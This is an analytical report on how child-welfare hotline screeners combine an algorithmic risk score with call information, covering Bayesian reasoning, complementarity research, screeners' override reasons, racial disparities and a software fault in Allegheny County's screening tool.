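The likelihood ratios here are invented, since nobody has published real ones for call details. Suppose a detail from the call comes up for 40% of the children who are later removed and 10% of the others, a ratio of four. A child who scores 15 has about a 14% chance of removal, which is odds of 0.14/0.86, or 0.163. If the detail is present, multiplying by four raises the odds to 0.65, a chance of 39%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 children who score 15, about 140 will be removed and 860 won't.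 The detail comes up for 56 of the 140 and 86 of the 860, so 56 of the 142 children with the detail, or 39%, will be removed. If the team asks and learns that the detail is absent, the chance falls to about 10%.

A reassuring detail lowers the estimate in the same way. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal, and a detail a quarter as common among children later removed as among those who were not brings that down to 19%. The child who scored 20 is then at lower risk than the child who scored 15. But the worrying detail would raise the chance for a child who scored 1 from below 0.5% to 2% at most, so how much a detail matters depends on the score.

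A team needs the percentage to do this calculation. Teams in the trial county seem to have thought only in scores from 1 to 20. A team that does this and adds a point or two for a bad detail would probably add too little in this example, because the detail has moved the child about three-quarters of the way from the risk at a score of 15 to the risk at 20.

What the caller says may also be false. Suppose an angry former partner mentions the detail whenever it is true, and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. The team would then hear it for about 58% of children later removed and 37% of the others. The ratio of these rates is 1.6 instead of 4, so hearing the detail raises the chance of removal from 14% to only 20%.

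### Counting the same fact twice

The rule compares children with the same records. Suppose a caller mentions that a child's older brother was once in foster care. The Colorado model relies mainly on such history, so the score probably already reflects this. The table gives an invented example of 10,000 children, whom the model divides into two groups.

| | Later removed | With a brother once in care | Not removed | With a brother once in care |
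|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 200 | 10 (5%) | 7,800 | 390 (5%) |
| High score | 800 | 400 (50%) | 1,200 | 600 (50%) |
| All children | 1,000 | 410 (41%) | 9,000 | 990 (11%) |

Children who are later removed are nearly four times as likely as other children to have a brother who was once in care. Among children with the same score, the brother's history makes no difference to the chance of removal, because the score already reflects it. A child with a high score has a 40% chance of removal with or without that history. A screener who multiplies the odds of removal by the overall ratio would estimate the chance at 71%.

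Workers also tend to learn the overall ratio from experience. A worker who has seen many removals will remember how often those families had a history, but is unlikely to remember how often families with the same score and no removal had one. Holstein and colleagues add that call screeners have told interviewers they were unsure which information the model had.

Facts within a call can also overlap. One team in the trial heard about a threat to kill someone and about a gun. If each fact had a likelihood ratio of four and the two were unrelated, together they would raise the chance from 14% to 72%. If callers who mention one nearly always mention the other, the second fact adds almost nothing, and the chance rises only to about 39%.

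Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and model it mathematically. In their model, the human and the AI each see some of a pool of small, equally useful clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. When the overlap is low, the AI's advice helps even a human who treats the two sources as independent. When it is middling, a weak AI makes that human's decisions worse, and only a stronger one improves them. When it is high, the human and AI together are never the best choice, so either the human or the AI should decide alone.

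The more of a family's history a screening team studies before opening the score, the more its information overlaps with the model's, and the greater the risk of counting the same facts twice. A team that has heard only the narrative has almost no overlap with the model.

But the model assumes that people make the best possible use of their own clues before they get the AI's advice. Screeners had the records for years and did not weigh them well, so a score could still help a team that has read every page. Amin and colleagues cite some evidence of the general problem, from an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances because the radiologists combined the predictions imperfectly with their own information.

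### Broken legs

Psychologists have argued about exceptions to statistical predictions since at least the 1950s. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, gave the best-known example. A formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows the person has just broken a leg can do better. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare.

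Meehl's book also quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. He is right if we know something more about that person. Bayes' rule deals with this objection by narrowing the group from all children with the same records to those who also share the additional detail. If we know nothing more, the group's rate is the best estimate available.

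A broken leg is so useful because its likelihood ratio is extreme, and few facts in a hotline call have a ratio near that. To lower the chance of removal from 48% to 5% for a child who scores 20, a reassuring fact would have to be about 18 times as common among children who stay at home as among children later removed. A child's lack of fear about going home is almost certainly not that strong a sign. To raise the chance to 50% for a child who scores 1, a worrying fact would have to be about 200 times as common among children later removed, as a deliberate third-degree burn might be.

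People seem to find too many exceptions to a formula. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl warned in 1989 that when clinicians are free to depart from one, their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. This can happen even to a careful worker. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 high-scoring referrals contain a fact that justifies overriding the score. A screener recognises all 20, but also overrides the score in a tenth of the other 980. The screener has judged about 90% of the referrals correctly, yet 98 of the 118 overrides are mistakes.

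The warning against overriding a formula came mainly from settings where the clinician and the formula had mostly the same facts. A screener who has just heard the call has information the model lacks. But the warning still applies to a screener who overrides the score because something in the family's file looks unusual.

Recent theory supports this distinction. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) compares an algorithm that uses the same long list of facts for everyone with a human who learns fewer facts but can choose them to suit the person. Even if the conversation always turns up the facts that help that person most, the average benefit of this tailoring shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows. With enough possible facts, someone who wants an accurate assessment should prefer the algorithm. Fourteen can be enough if the human sees 10% of them and the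 algorithm 90%.

The result assumes that nobody knows beforehand which of the extra facts matter. It can fail if only a few facts matter, or if people know in advance what some of them mean. Iakovlev and Liang also leave out information that only the human can get. Both limits matter at a hotline, where everyone knows that a loaded gun is important and the model never receives the narrative. The theory therefore gives screeners little reason to think they can beat the model by picking out informative entries from the records, but it is not an argument against using the same time to ask the caller another question.

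### When can the two together do better than either?

Complementarity has a simple formal definition. If *E* is the average error of a set of decisions, then the screener and the model are complementary when

$$E_{\text{together}} < \min(E_{\text{screener}},\, E_{\text{model}})$$

This is a stricter test than whether the score helps screeners, because a score could greatly improve their decisions and the model alone could still do better.

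Amin and colleagues prove a result that shows what complementarity requires. For common measures of error in a stated probability, the improvement over the human alone is

$$E_{\text{screener}} - E_{\text{together}} = G_{\text{score}} - M$$

where *G*<sub>score</sub> is what a perfect reasoner would gain from adding the score to what the screener knows, and *M* is the extra error from combining them badly. The same algebra gives the improvement over the model alone, with *G*<sub>call</sub>, the gain from adding the screener's knowledge to the score, in place of *G*<sub>score</sub>. So each side must have something to add, and *M* must be smaller than both gains. In the notation above, *Z* must help to predict *Y* among families with the same *X*, and the screener must weigh it well enough.

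The 1,000 children who scored 15 give an idea of what counts as well enough. The table uses the average squared error, which is the squared gap between the stated chance of removal and what happened (1 for a removal, 0 otherwise), averaged over the children, so lower is better.

| Use of the worrying detail | Chance given to the 142 with it | Chance given to the 858 without it | Average squared error |
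|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 14% | 14% | 0.120 |
| Counted once | 39% | 10% | 0.110 |
| Counted twice | 72% | 10% | 0.125 |

The screener who counts the detail twice does worse than the model alone, even though the detail is true, relevant and missing from the records. Having information the model lacks therefore does not guarantee that the screener and model together will do better than either alone. Underweighting the detail is safer here, because any estimate between 14% and 39% for the 142 children is still better than one that ignores it.

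The gains can also be large. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one flag is known, the chance of disease is 6.5%, which might not justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83%. Averaging the two 6.5% estimates would still give 6.5%.

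Some theories treat the human and the algorithm together as a kind of average. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) gives the human's influence on each prediction a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is the same in every case, the pair's error can only fall between the human's and the algorithm's. The pair can do better than both only if the weight shifts towards whichever is better at that kind of case. A screener would have to rely more on the score when the call is vague, and more on the call when it contains specific, credible information.

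People may rely on algorithms too much when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites this finding from work by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

Researchers can in principle measure whether screeners and the model each have useful information that the other lacks. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value of a piece of information as the improvement an ideal decision-maker would get by adding it to decisions someone has already made. Researchers could estimate the value of what only the screeners know by measuring the improvement from adding their decisions to the model's predictions. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses the same idea to find available information that people don't use in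 their decisions. Both methods measure what an ideal reasoner could gain, so they provide little information about *M*. They also require data on how each case turned out, and agencies see some outcomes only for the families they investigate.

### What happens in experiments

Most experiments have not found complementarity, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. That shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as screeners do.

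*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update, found the same pattern in newer studies. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Newer AI has therefore not solved the problem, though results still varied widely between studies.

Pairs of people and AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better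 at knowing when to trust themselves.

These averages don't apply directly to a hotline. In both of those tasks, the person and the AI judged the same photograph or review. Screeners have information from the call that the model lacks, which should improve their chances. But participants in such experiments can often learn from feedback, while screeners rarely find out what happened to a family. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that the experiments may not represent how people use AI at work.

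Explaining the AI's advice or stating its confidence made no significant difference on average. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which studied people solving problems with chatbots, links the gains to skill in questioning the AI, checking for errors and judging how much to rely on it. A screener who sees a score of 16 cannot question the model as they could a chatbot, but can check whether the records behind the score belong to the right people.

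### A correct score does not settle the decision

Suppose a screener has combined everything perfectly and knows the exact chance of removal. That still may not show whether to investigate, because the purpose of an investigation is to make a child safer. The relevant quantity is the expected benefit:

$$B = E[\text{harm without an investigation} \mid X,Z] - E[\text{harm with one} \mid X,Z]$$

Suppose an agency has time to investigate only one of two families. Children in the first family have a 40% chance of serious harm, but a caseworker already sees them every week, so an investigation would lower the chance only to 38%. Nobody is visiting the second family, and an investigation would lower the chance of serious harm there from 15% to 8%. Although the first family is at much higher risk, investigating 100 families like it would prevent serious harm in about 2 of them, compared with about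 7 of 100 families like the second.

The first family is a realistic example. Grimon and Mills report that many high-scoring children in the trial county already had open cases, and that within the previous year the agency had investigated 30% of those with the highest score. Their scores are high partly because of that contact, and another investigation may add less because of it. But it may add a great deal if the call describes something new.

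Predicted removal is a poor guide to how much a family would benefit from a visit for another reason. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that a social worker's visit may reduce the danger, and that many families can get help without losing their children. Learning that a parent needs treatment and wants it might lower the estimated chance of removal, so Bayes' rule would move the family down the list, even though that fact might be the best reason to send someone. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that an agency that investigates mainly the families likely to lose a child could miss others it might have helped, and that families would come to see it as an adversary.

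Benefit is harder to estimate than risk. Each family is either investigated or not, so nobody observes both outcomes in the formula, and an investigation can make removal more likely simply by bringing problems to a court's attention. The Colorado trial randomised access to the score, not investigations, so it cannot directly show how much particular kinds of family benefit from being investigated. Screeners have to judge benefit largely from the call and their knowledge of local services, and weigh it against the burden on the family, since investigations can be intrusive and traumatic. The legal limits on screening apply whatever the expected benefit.

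## Why do screeners say they override the score?

Two papers describe what Allegheny's screeners do when a risk score does not fit what they have heard on a call. Both draw on the same fieldwork, which *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports most fully. Over two visits in July 2021, researchers spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They asked staff to think aloud as they worked and interviewed most of them for about 47 minutes. They watched 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation made with the score, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) adds an analysis of screening decisions from 2015 to 2018.

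Screeners gave four kinds of reason for overriding a score: they knew facts that the model lacked, they thought it misread the records, they had a different aim, or they were concerned about law, workload or fairness. Only overrides based on facts the model lacked add information to the score.

A mismatch doesn't always lead to an override. One supervisor described talking with colleagues about a score of 19 that nothing in the allegations seemed to justify. Supervisors can also send a report back for more information, or send someone to check on the family if a child is very young.

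All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said they used the score when they were unsure. One found it helpful for reports of a dirty house, where personal values might influence the decision. This is roughly how the score should complement their judgment, since it should count for more when the call is less conclusive. But screeners generally ignored scores from about 10 to 14, which they found hard to interpret, and one followed the score more when in a hurry.

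### Facts the model lacks

Screeners told Kawakami and colleagues about a referral with a low score in which the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and workers screened the referral in. In another case, the score seemed high mainly because the referral included the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The model could have had data on his jail record but not on the lack of contact. There was no other sign of immediate danger, so workers overrode the score.

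Screeners also considered why someone was calling. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener review a referral from a divorced couple who had reported each other three times, and none of the reports had been substantiated. Repeated referrals raise the score regardless of the caller's motive.

Many overrides are based on both new and old facts. In another referral, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The tool showed a low-risk protocol, but the screener planned to override it because the allegation was serious and the family had one earlier report like it. The model can include past referrals for medical neglect but not the current one, so the new allegation was the better reason to override.

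### Doubts about how the model reads the records

Six screeners and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the model scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. One screener dismissed a parent's criminal record because the parent had stayed out of trouble for a decade and seemed to have started a new life. Another said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study.

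These screeners had the same record as the model but weighted it differently, and the model can estimate how much it should count from far more cases with known outcomes than they can. Evidence from the call that the person has changed their life could justify an override, but the age of the conviction alone is a weak reason.

Some of the screeners' doubts are well founded. One pointed out that people with private insurance see private therapists, whose records never reach the county. This is a good reason to distrust a low score for a privately insured family, but a weaker reason to dismiss a high score for a poorer family, because the referrals and jail terms in its records did happen.

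### A different aim

Most screeners said they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, whereas the model predicts removal from home within two years. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether the parents had drug problems. Cheng and colleagues point out that a lack of food would harm a child much sooner than two years.

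The county knew about this difference and hoped the score would make screeners consider the longer term as well. Some were willing to, but weren't sure how a two-year risk should affect a decision about today's call. Others thought removal was the wrong thing to predict. One said that a teenager may enter foster care after a quarrel with a parent, without any abuse. Another noted that the agency's involvement itself makes removal more likely.

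In one referral, a judge had told the agency to look into the family of a child who was in custody. The family had a long history, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to screen out the referral because an investigation would be useless while the child was locked up. The score may have predicted removal well, but the screener was considering what a visit would achieve.

### Law, workload and fairness

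Allegheny's screeners seldom mentioned the law in the interviews, probably because they use the score only where state law leaves the decision to them. The clearest example of a legal reason for overriding the score is the Colorado training case about a family with a long history.

Researchers watched a supervisor screen out a referral that scored 13, partly to spare caseworkers the extra work. Caseworkers had complained to this supervisor about referrals screened in because of the high-risk protocol. The supervisor found those decisions hard to explain because caseworkers never see the score.

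Five screeners said they considered a family's race to allow for bias in who gets reported. One was reviewing a report about a fifteen-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist in five years. The screener believed the dentist had failed to report the family because the boy was white. Reporters may well be biased, but a screener cannot tell from a general belief about bias whether a particular report is true.

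Screeners are also under some pressure not to override the score. Staff knew that an analytics team met every month to discuss how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol, and some said they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement. Overriding the protocol also requires a written explanation, which they found tedious. So when a decision matches the score, the screener may still have had a good reason to disagree.

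### What screeners believed about the model

Most of the staff knew little about how the model worked. Few remembered any training beyond how to run the tool, and one asked the interviewer which inputs it used. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would change the inputs to get the score they wanted. Most screeners in the early 2017 survey did understand the data sources. But five of the nine in the later study had used the tool since they started the job, so they had probably joined after its launch.

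Screeners worked out their own theories about the score. They bet on what a score would be, compared notes, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a family member to see what changed. Kawakami and colleagues compared some of these theories with the county's published documents.

| What screeners believed | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| Repeated referrals raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
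| More people on a referral means a higher score | Partly correct: more parents, alleged perpetrators or victims raise it, but more children lower it |
| The current allegation has little or no effect | Wrong since late 2018, when the county added broad categories |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | Out of date: the county dropped this input in November 2018 |

Kawakami and colleagues may have checked some beliefs against a model that the county had already replaced. They cite a 2017 report for the weights and mention a negative weight for neurotic disorders, but the second model no longer used diagnoses.

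Screeners disagreed about whether the current allegation affects the score. One told the researchers that it didn't, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse by a caregiver to a referral, reran it, and saw the score rise. Another believed that it did, and avoided entering too many allegations in case they raised the score unfairly.

A screener who wrongly thinks the model ignores allegations may count a mother's reported drug use twice, once in the score and again in their own judgment. A screener who leaves the allegation out makes the score too low, and anyone who reads the score later won't know that the allegation is missing.

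A wrong belief can also lead a screener to ignore a useful score. A supervisor who thinks public benefits explain a score of 19 may dismiss it, when it comes from recent referrals and a parent's time in jail. One screener admitted that staff constantly assumed a single factor "has to be driving the score". Several screeners also distrusted the tool because it surprised them. One supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change to the inputs.

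Rerunning the tool without one person is a better way to see how much they affect the score than guessing. If removing an absent father lowers the score from 19 to 9, much of it depended on him, but if it stays at 19, his record does not explain it. Staff can do little of this, though, because they have to keep the official referral accurate. Several wanted a way to try such changes openly.

### The racial gap under the score alone

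Cheng and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if decisions had been based on the score alone. They used 51,750 child-referrals from August 2016 to May 2018, excluding those that screeners had no real power to decide. Their hypothetical rule screened in every child with a score of 15 or more, which the tool's display labelled high risk, and screened out everyone else. They used corrected scores, so some differ from the faulty ones screeners saw at the time.

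The rule would have screened in 71.0% of Black children and 50.9% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who could see the score, screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points. The workers' gap was also smaller than the rule's at every other cut-off the researchers tried, from 10 to 20.

The county then said its own analysts had used different data and exclusions, and supplied a new file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work with 35,697 child-referrals. The gap was 17.9 points under the rule (67.9% against 50.0%) and 7.1 points under the workers (50.2% against 43.1%). Before the county introduced the tool, the gap in workers' decisions was 7.8 points. The workers avoided the wider gap that the rule would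 have created, but the gap in their own decisions hardly changed.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that workers achieved the smaller gap by considering the whole referral, adjusting for the model's limits and consulting each other, but the counts in the original paper allow a simpler explanation.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would screen in | 71% | 51% |
| Share of these that workers screened out | 31% | 35% |
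| Rule would screen out | 29% | 49% |
| Share of these that workers screened in | 45% | 40% |

When the rule would have made the same decision for a Black child and a white child, workers were slightly more likely to screen in the Black child. This may only mean that Black children tended to have higher scores on each side of the cut-off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also found that workers' willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would compound earlier injustice.

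The gap narrowed because workers disagreed with the rule so often. If they had ignored race and overridden the rule at random, at their average rates of 33% for its screen-ins and 42% for its screen-outs, the gap would have shrunk to about 5 points, which is less than the 9 they produced. The smaller gap is therefore poor evidence that workers were using facts the model lacked. It may not be an improvement either, since Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate unjustified differences from those that reflect real differences in need.

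Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, called the research a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county uses the tool, according to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). She said Allegheny would never let the tool decide alone. The county didn't dispute the figures but objected that the data were old. Dalton's objection to the scenario is fair, since the rule was never county policy, but the comparison is still relevant to any agency considering automating these decisions. The comparison doesn't show how giving people a score affects racial gaps, which Grimon and Mills tested directly in their Colorado trial.

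The rerun reversed another of the paper's findings. Cheng and colleagues had counted a screen-in as correct if the child was removed within two years or referred again within two months, and a screen-out as correct if neither happened. By that measure, the rule was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the new data, the rule was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither analysis could settle whether the rule or the workers were more accurate. Both analyses also compared workers' decisions with outcomes that many of the workers were not trying to predict.

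### How far to trust the explanations

People don't always know what influences them. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues that they had never changed a recommendation because of the score. The researchers then watched the same screener see a high score, switch from screening out to screening in, and say "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low to trigger the mandatory screen-in.

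Staff's explanations for the racial gap may be especially unreliable. In 2021, researchers showed them figures from 2016 to 2018 and asked for their thoughts, so some may have been explaining a result they had just learned about. Anti-discrimination law may also make staff reluctant to say they consider race. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". The arithmetic is more consistent with that account than with a deliberate correction.

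The study also cannot show how common each kind of reason is. It covers thirteen people in one office, who are likely to remember striking cases where they felt the score was wrong. The written explanations for overrides could provide a larger sample, but neither paper analyses them. These explanations would also be biased, because staff write them for managers who monitor overrides, and some staff see no point in writing them. They cover only screen-outs against the high-risk protocol, so they would miss cases like the visiting relative, where a screener acted on a danger despite a low score.

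Records of actual decisions partly support screeners' claim that they rely on their own judgement. In an early study summarised by Allegheny County DHS, screeners rated each referral from 1 to 3 for risk and for the severity of the threat to the child's safety. Their decisions followed the product of these two ratings more closely than they followed the tool's score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. But senior workers were far more likely than less experienced workers to screen in referrals with similar scores and characteristics, so some of their disagreement with the score may reflect a general preference for investigating.

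## Do screeners notice when the score is wrong?

Interviews can show why screeners override scores, but not whether those scores were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers partly test this. From the tool's launch in August 2016 until February 2019, it often showed screeners the wrong score, and they did not know about the fault.

### How the fault changed the scores

The tool looked up a family's records while the screener was still working on the referral, and for some inputs the lookup wrongly returned a zero. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a likely cause was that programmers had written some lookups to search the database's final tables, when the data on a new referral were still in temporary ones. If a lookup missed a parent's earlier case, for example, the tool counted no case, and the score would usually be too low. A zero could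 also raise the score if it replaced a value that normally lowered it.

Analysts later recalculated the scores. The new scores are "correct" only in that the model would have produced them without the fault, and they can still be poor guides to a child's safety. Some differ from the originals for reasons unrelated to the fault, such as staff naming a different alleged perpetrator as they learned more.

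*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the two sets of scores on 11,802 referrals that had a score and left the screener a choice. Its data run from January 2015 to December 2017, but nobody saw a score before the launch in August 2016, so these referrals probably all came after it. A later version of the paper used 12,680 referrals from before the launch and 10,946 from after it. Of the later group, 53% had a score that was too low, 24% had one that was too high, and 22% had the correct one. Most errors were small, and about 10% of scores were off by more than five points.

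The fault did more damage to the "mandatory screen-in" flag, an early form of the high-risk protocol. The tool was supposed to flag any referral on which a child scored 18 or more for placement. In the later sample, 2,849 referrals should have had the flag, but only 891 of them did. Another 41 referrals had the flag by mistake.

### Screeners made up for low scores but rarely for high ones

When the tool showed a score from 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the referrals with understated scores and about 30% of the others, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Their investigation rate for referrals that should have had the flag was also about the same whatever score the tool showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

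Screeners did much less to make up for scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated referrals with overstated scores about as often as referrals correctly given the same scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, which covers 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, found the same imbalance. Among referrals showing the same score, screeners were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low than if it was correct, but only 2 points less likely if it was too high.

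Staff may prefer to investigate when in doubt, or they may find overstated scores harder to spot. The second explanation fits the way the fault worked. If the tool missed a record that should have raised the score, the screener could find that record in the file and worry about it. But a screener could only recognize that a missing record should have lowered the score by knowing how the model used it, and few screeners knew the model that well.

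There is only weak evidence that the top band is an exception. Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged referrals and 57% of those with a mistaken flag. If the first paper had about as many mistaken flags as the later version, 57% is only about 23 of 41 referrals, too small a sample to reliably distinguish 57% from 66%.

The later version came closer to the opposite conclusion. It compared referrals with a mistaken flag to similar referrals without one, and found that the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the flag. Investigators were then less likely to open or reopen a case for these families. Both versions' results could be true, since a mistaken flag may persuade some screeners, but fewer than a justified one would. Both are uncertain because there were only 41 referrals.

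### Did screeners correct the score or ignore it?

Automation bias means following a tool's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. A screener might close a worrying referral because the score is low, or investigate a harmless one because the score is high. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the tool is more accurate than one's own judgement.

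Hotline screeners make forecasts under time pressure, so they could plausibly show either automation bias (relying too much on the score) or algorithm aversion (relying on it too little). Automation bias gets worse under time pressure, according to studies that mostly involve tasks such as flying a plane or making a diagnosis, where a right answer exists at the time. Algorithm aversion has mostly been studied in forecasting, where even the best tool is often wrong.

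Screeners' decisions on referrals with understated scores are good evidence against strong automation bias, at least in those cases. But they do not show that screeners noticed any errors. A screener who never looked at the score would also investigate more of these referrals, because the families' records are more worrying than their scores indicate.

Screeners did not completely ignore the tool. According to the first paper, they investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the referrals that qualified for a flag based on the correct scores, up from 58% before the launch. The flag itself cannot explain much of this increase, because most of these referrals never displayed it. According to the later version, most of them still had fairly high scores, and the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family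 history in general.

Decisions followed the displayed score more closely after the county fixed the fault. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that, among otherwise similar referrals, ten extra points on the score went with a chance of investigation that was 6 percentage points higher during the fault and 19 percentage points higher after the fix. This suggests that screeners had been responding partly to the records behind the score. However, by then the county had also switched to a new model that included the current allegation, so the fix may explain only some of the change.

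Many screeners sensed that individual scores were wrong. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that in an early survey, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. They told a supervisor, contacted technical staff or checked the data themselves. Yet the fault lasted about two more years. The tool did not show its inputs, so screeners could not see the zeros, and a surprising score could have had many other causes.

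### How often staff overrode the flag

From December 2016 to November 2018, staff investigated 61% of flagged referrals and overrode the flag on the other 39%, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). They investigated 47% of referrals in the next band, 42% in the middle band and 31% in the lowest. The early study found overrides in only about a quarter of flagged cases. Staff may have followed the flag more often at that stage, or the study may have used a different sample.

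Staff may have good reasons for overriding the score, so a high override rate does not prove algorithm aversion. The county's explanation is that many flagged children are older and that the allegations about them do not seem like abuse or neglect to screeners. These children score high because of a long history with child protection and other services. The county adds that hospital data confirm they are at higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. It concluded that it should consider other support for them outside child protection.

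### What investigators found

The researchers judged screeners' choices by whether investigators accepted the families for services, which means opening a case. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence them directly. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, investigators accepted more than half of those with understated scores and 15% of the others. This suggests screeners had picked out families who needed help.

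The check is weaker than it looks, though. Investigators work for the same agency as screeners and may worry about a long family history for the same reasons. The later version also counts a referral as a good choice if the agency reopened an earlier case, which can happen only if the family has one. Families with longer histories had more records for the fault to miss, so they were probably more likely to have both an understated score and an old case to reopen.

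Acceptance also depends on county policy. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) compared the period before the tool with late 2019 to early 2021. The chance that an investigation led to an open case fell by 20% for GPS referrals and by 18.4% for CPS referrals, although the score is not used in CPS decisions. Such changes show that acceptance is not a fixed measure of need, though they matter less when researchers compare referrals from the same period.

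Acceptance did not rise much with the score. Under the first model, investigators accepted 45% of the flagged referrals they investigated and 35% of those in the lowest band. Screeners may have been good at finding the low-scoring families who needed help, or acceptance may have little to do with the risk of removal. The acceptance figures don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only families that screeners chose for investigation.

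### Recovering shared data is different from adding new facts

Screeners could still look up the correct records while the tool was using the wrong ones. Suppose the tool counted none of a mother's two earlier cases and gave her referral a score of 12 instead of 17. A screener who read her file and sent an investigator would have recovered information the model should already have had. This is valuable when the software fails, but it would add nothing to a correctly calculated score.

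The study therefore mainly tests how well people recover when the model miscalculates data that they can also see. It cannot isolate the value of facts that only the caller supplied. Screeners also knew the current allegation, which the first model did not use. If families with understated scores also tended to face more serious allegations, screeners would have investigated more of them even without checking their files.

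*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that the 27-point gap between understated and correct scores shrank to 16 points when the researchers accounted for differences in month and supervisor, and to 12 when they also accounted for details of the referral, such as the kinds of allegation, the ages of the people involved and whether a mandated reporter had called. The remaining gap may come from what screeners read in the records, the allegation narrative or both.

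The fault also did not affect families at random, since the researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the referral. If screeners had corrected for the errors perfectly, referrals with the same correct score would have had the same chance of investigation, whatever score the tool displayed. But in the later version, the odds of an investigation were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A lower score is unlikely to make a screener more worried, so these families probably differed in some way that the correct score did not capture.

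A good way to deal with this would be to check how often screeners investigated similar families before the launch, when they had no score. But neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not identify which earlier families it would have affected.

Ignoring the fault can also distort research on race. At the same displayed score, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals about Black children than those about white children. But white children were more likely to have overstated scores. When the researchers accounted for whether each score was too low, correct or too high, the gap fell to 0.2 percentage points. Most of the gap therefore came from the fault, though this does not rule out bias in the records used to produce the correct scores.

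The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites the research on the fault as evidence that staff use the score without relying on it too much. That reading is fair for scores that were too low but less convincing for scores that were too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* goes further and argues against full automation. If decisions had been fully automated, nobody would have made up for the missing records. But software can also check its own inputs on every referral, and in 2019 the county was building an automatic check for unusual changes in the data.

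### Did experienced workers cope better?

Many of the screeners in the study had learned the job before the tool existed, so they had practice reading the records themselves. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that this may be why they coped when the score was wrong, and that workers trained with the score might do worse.

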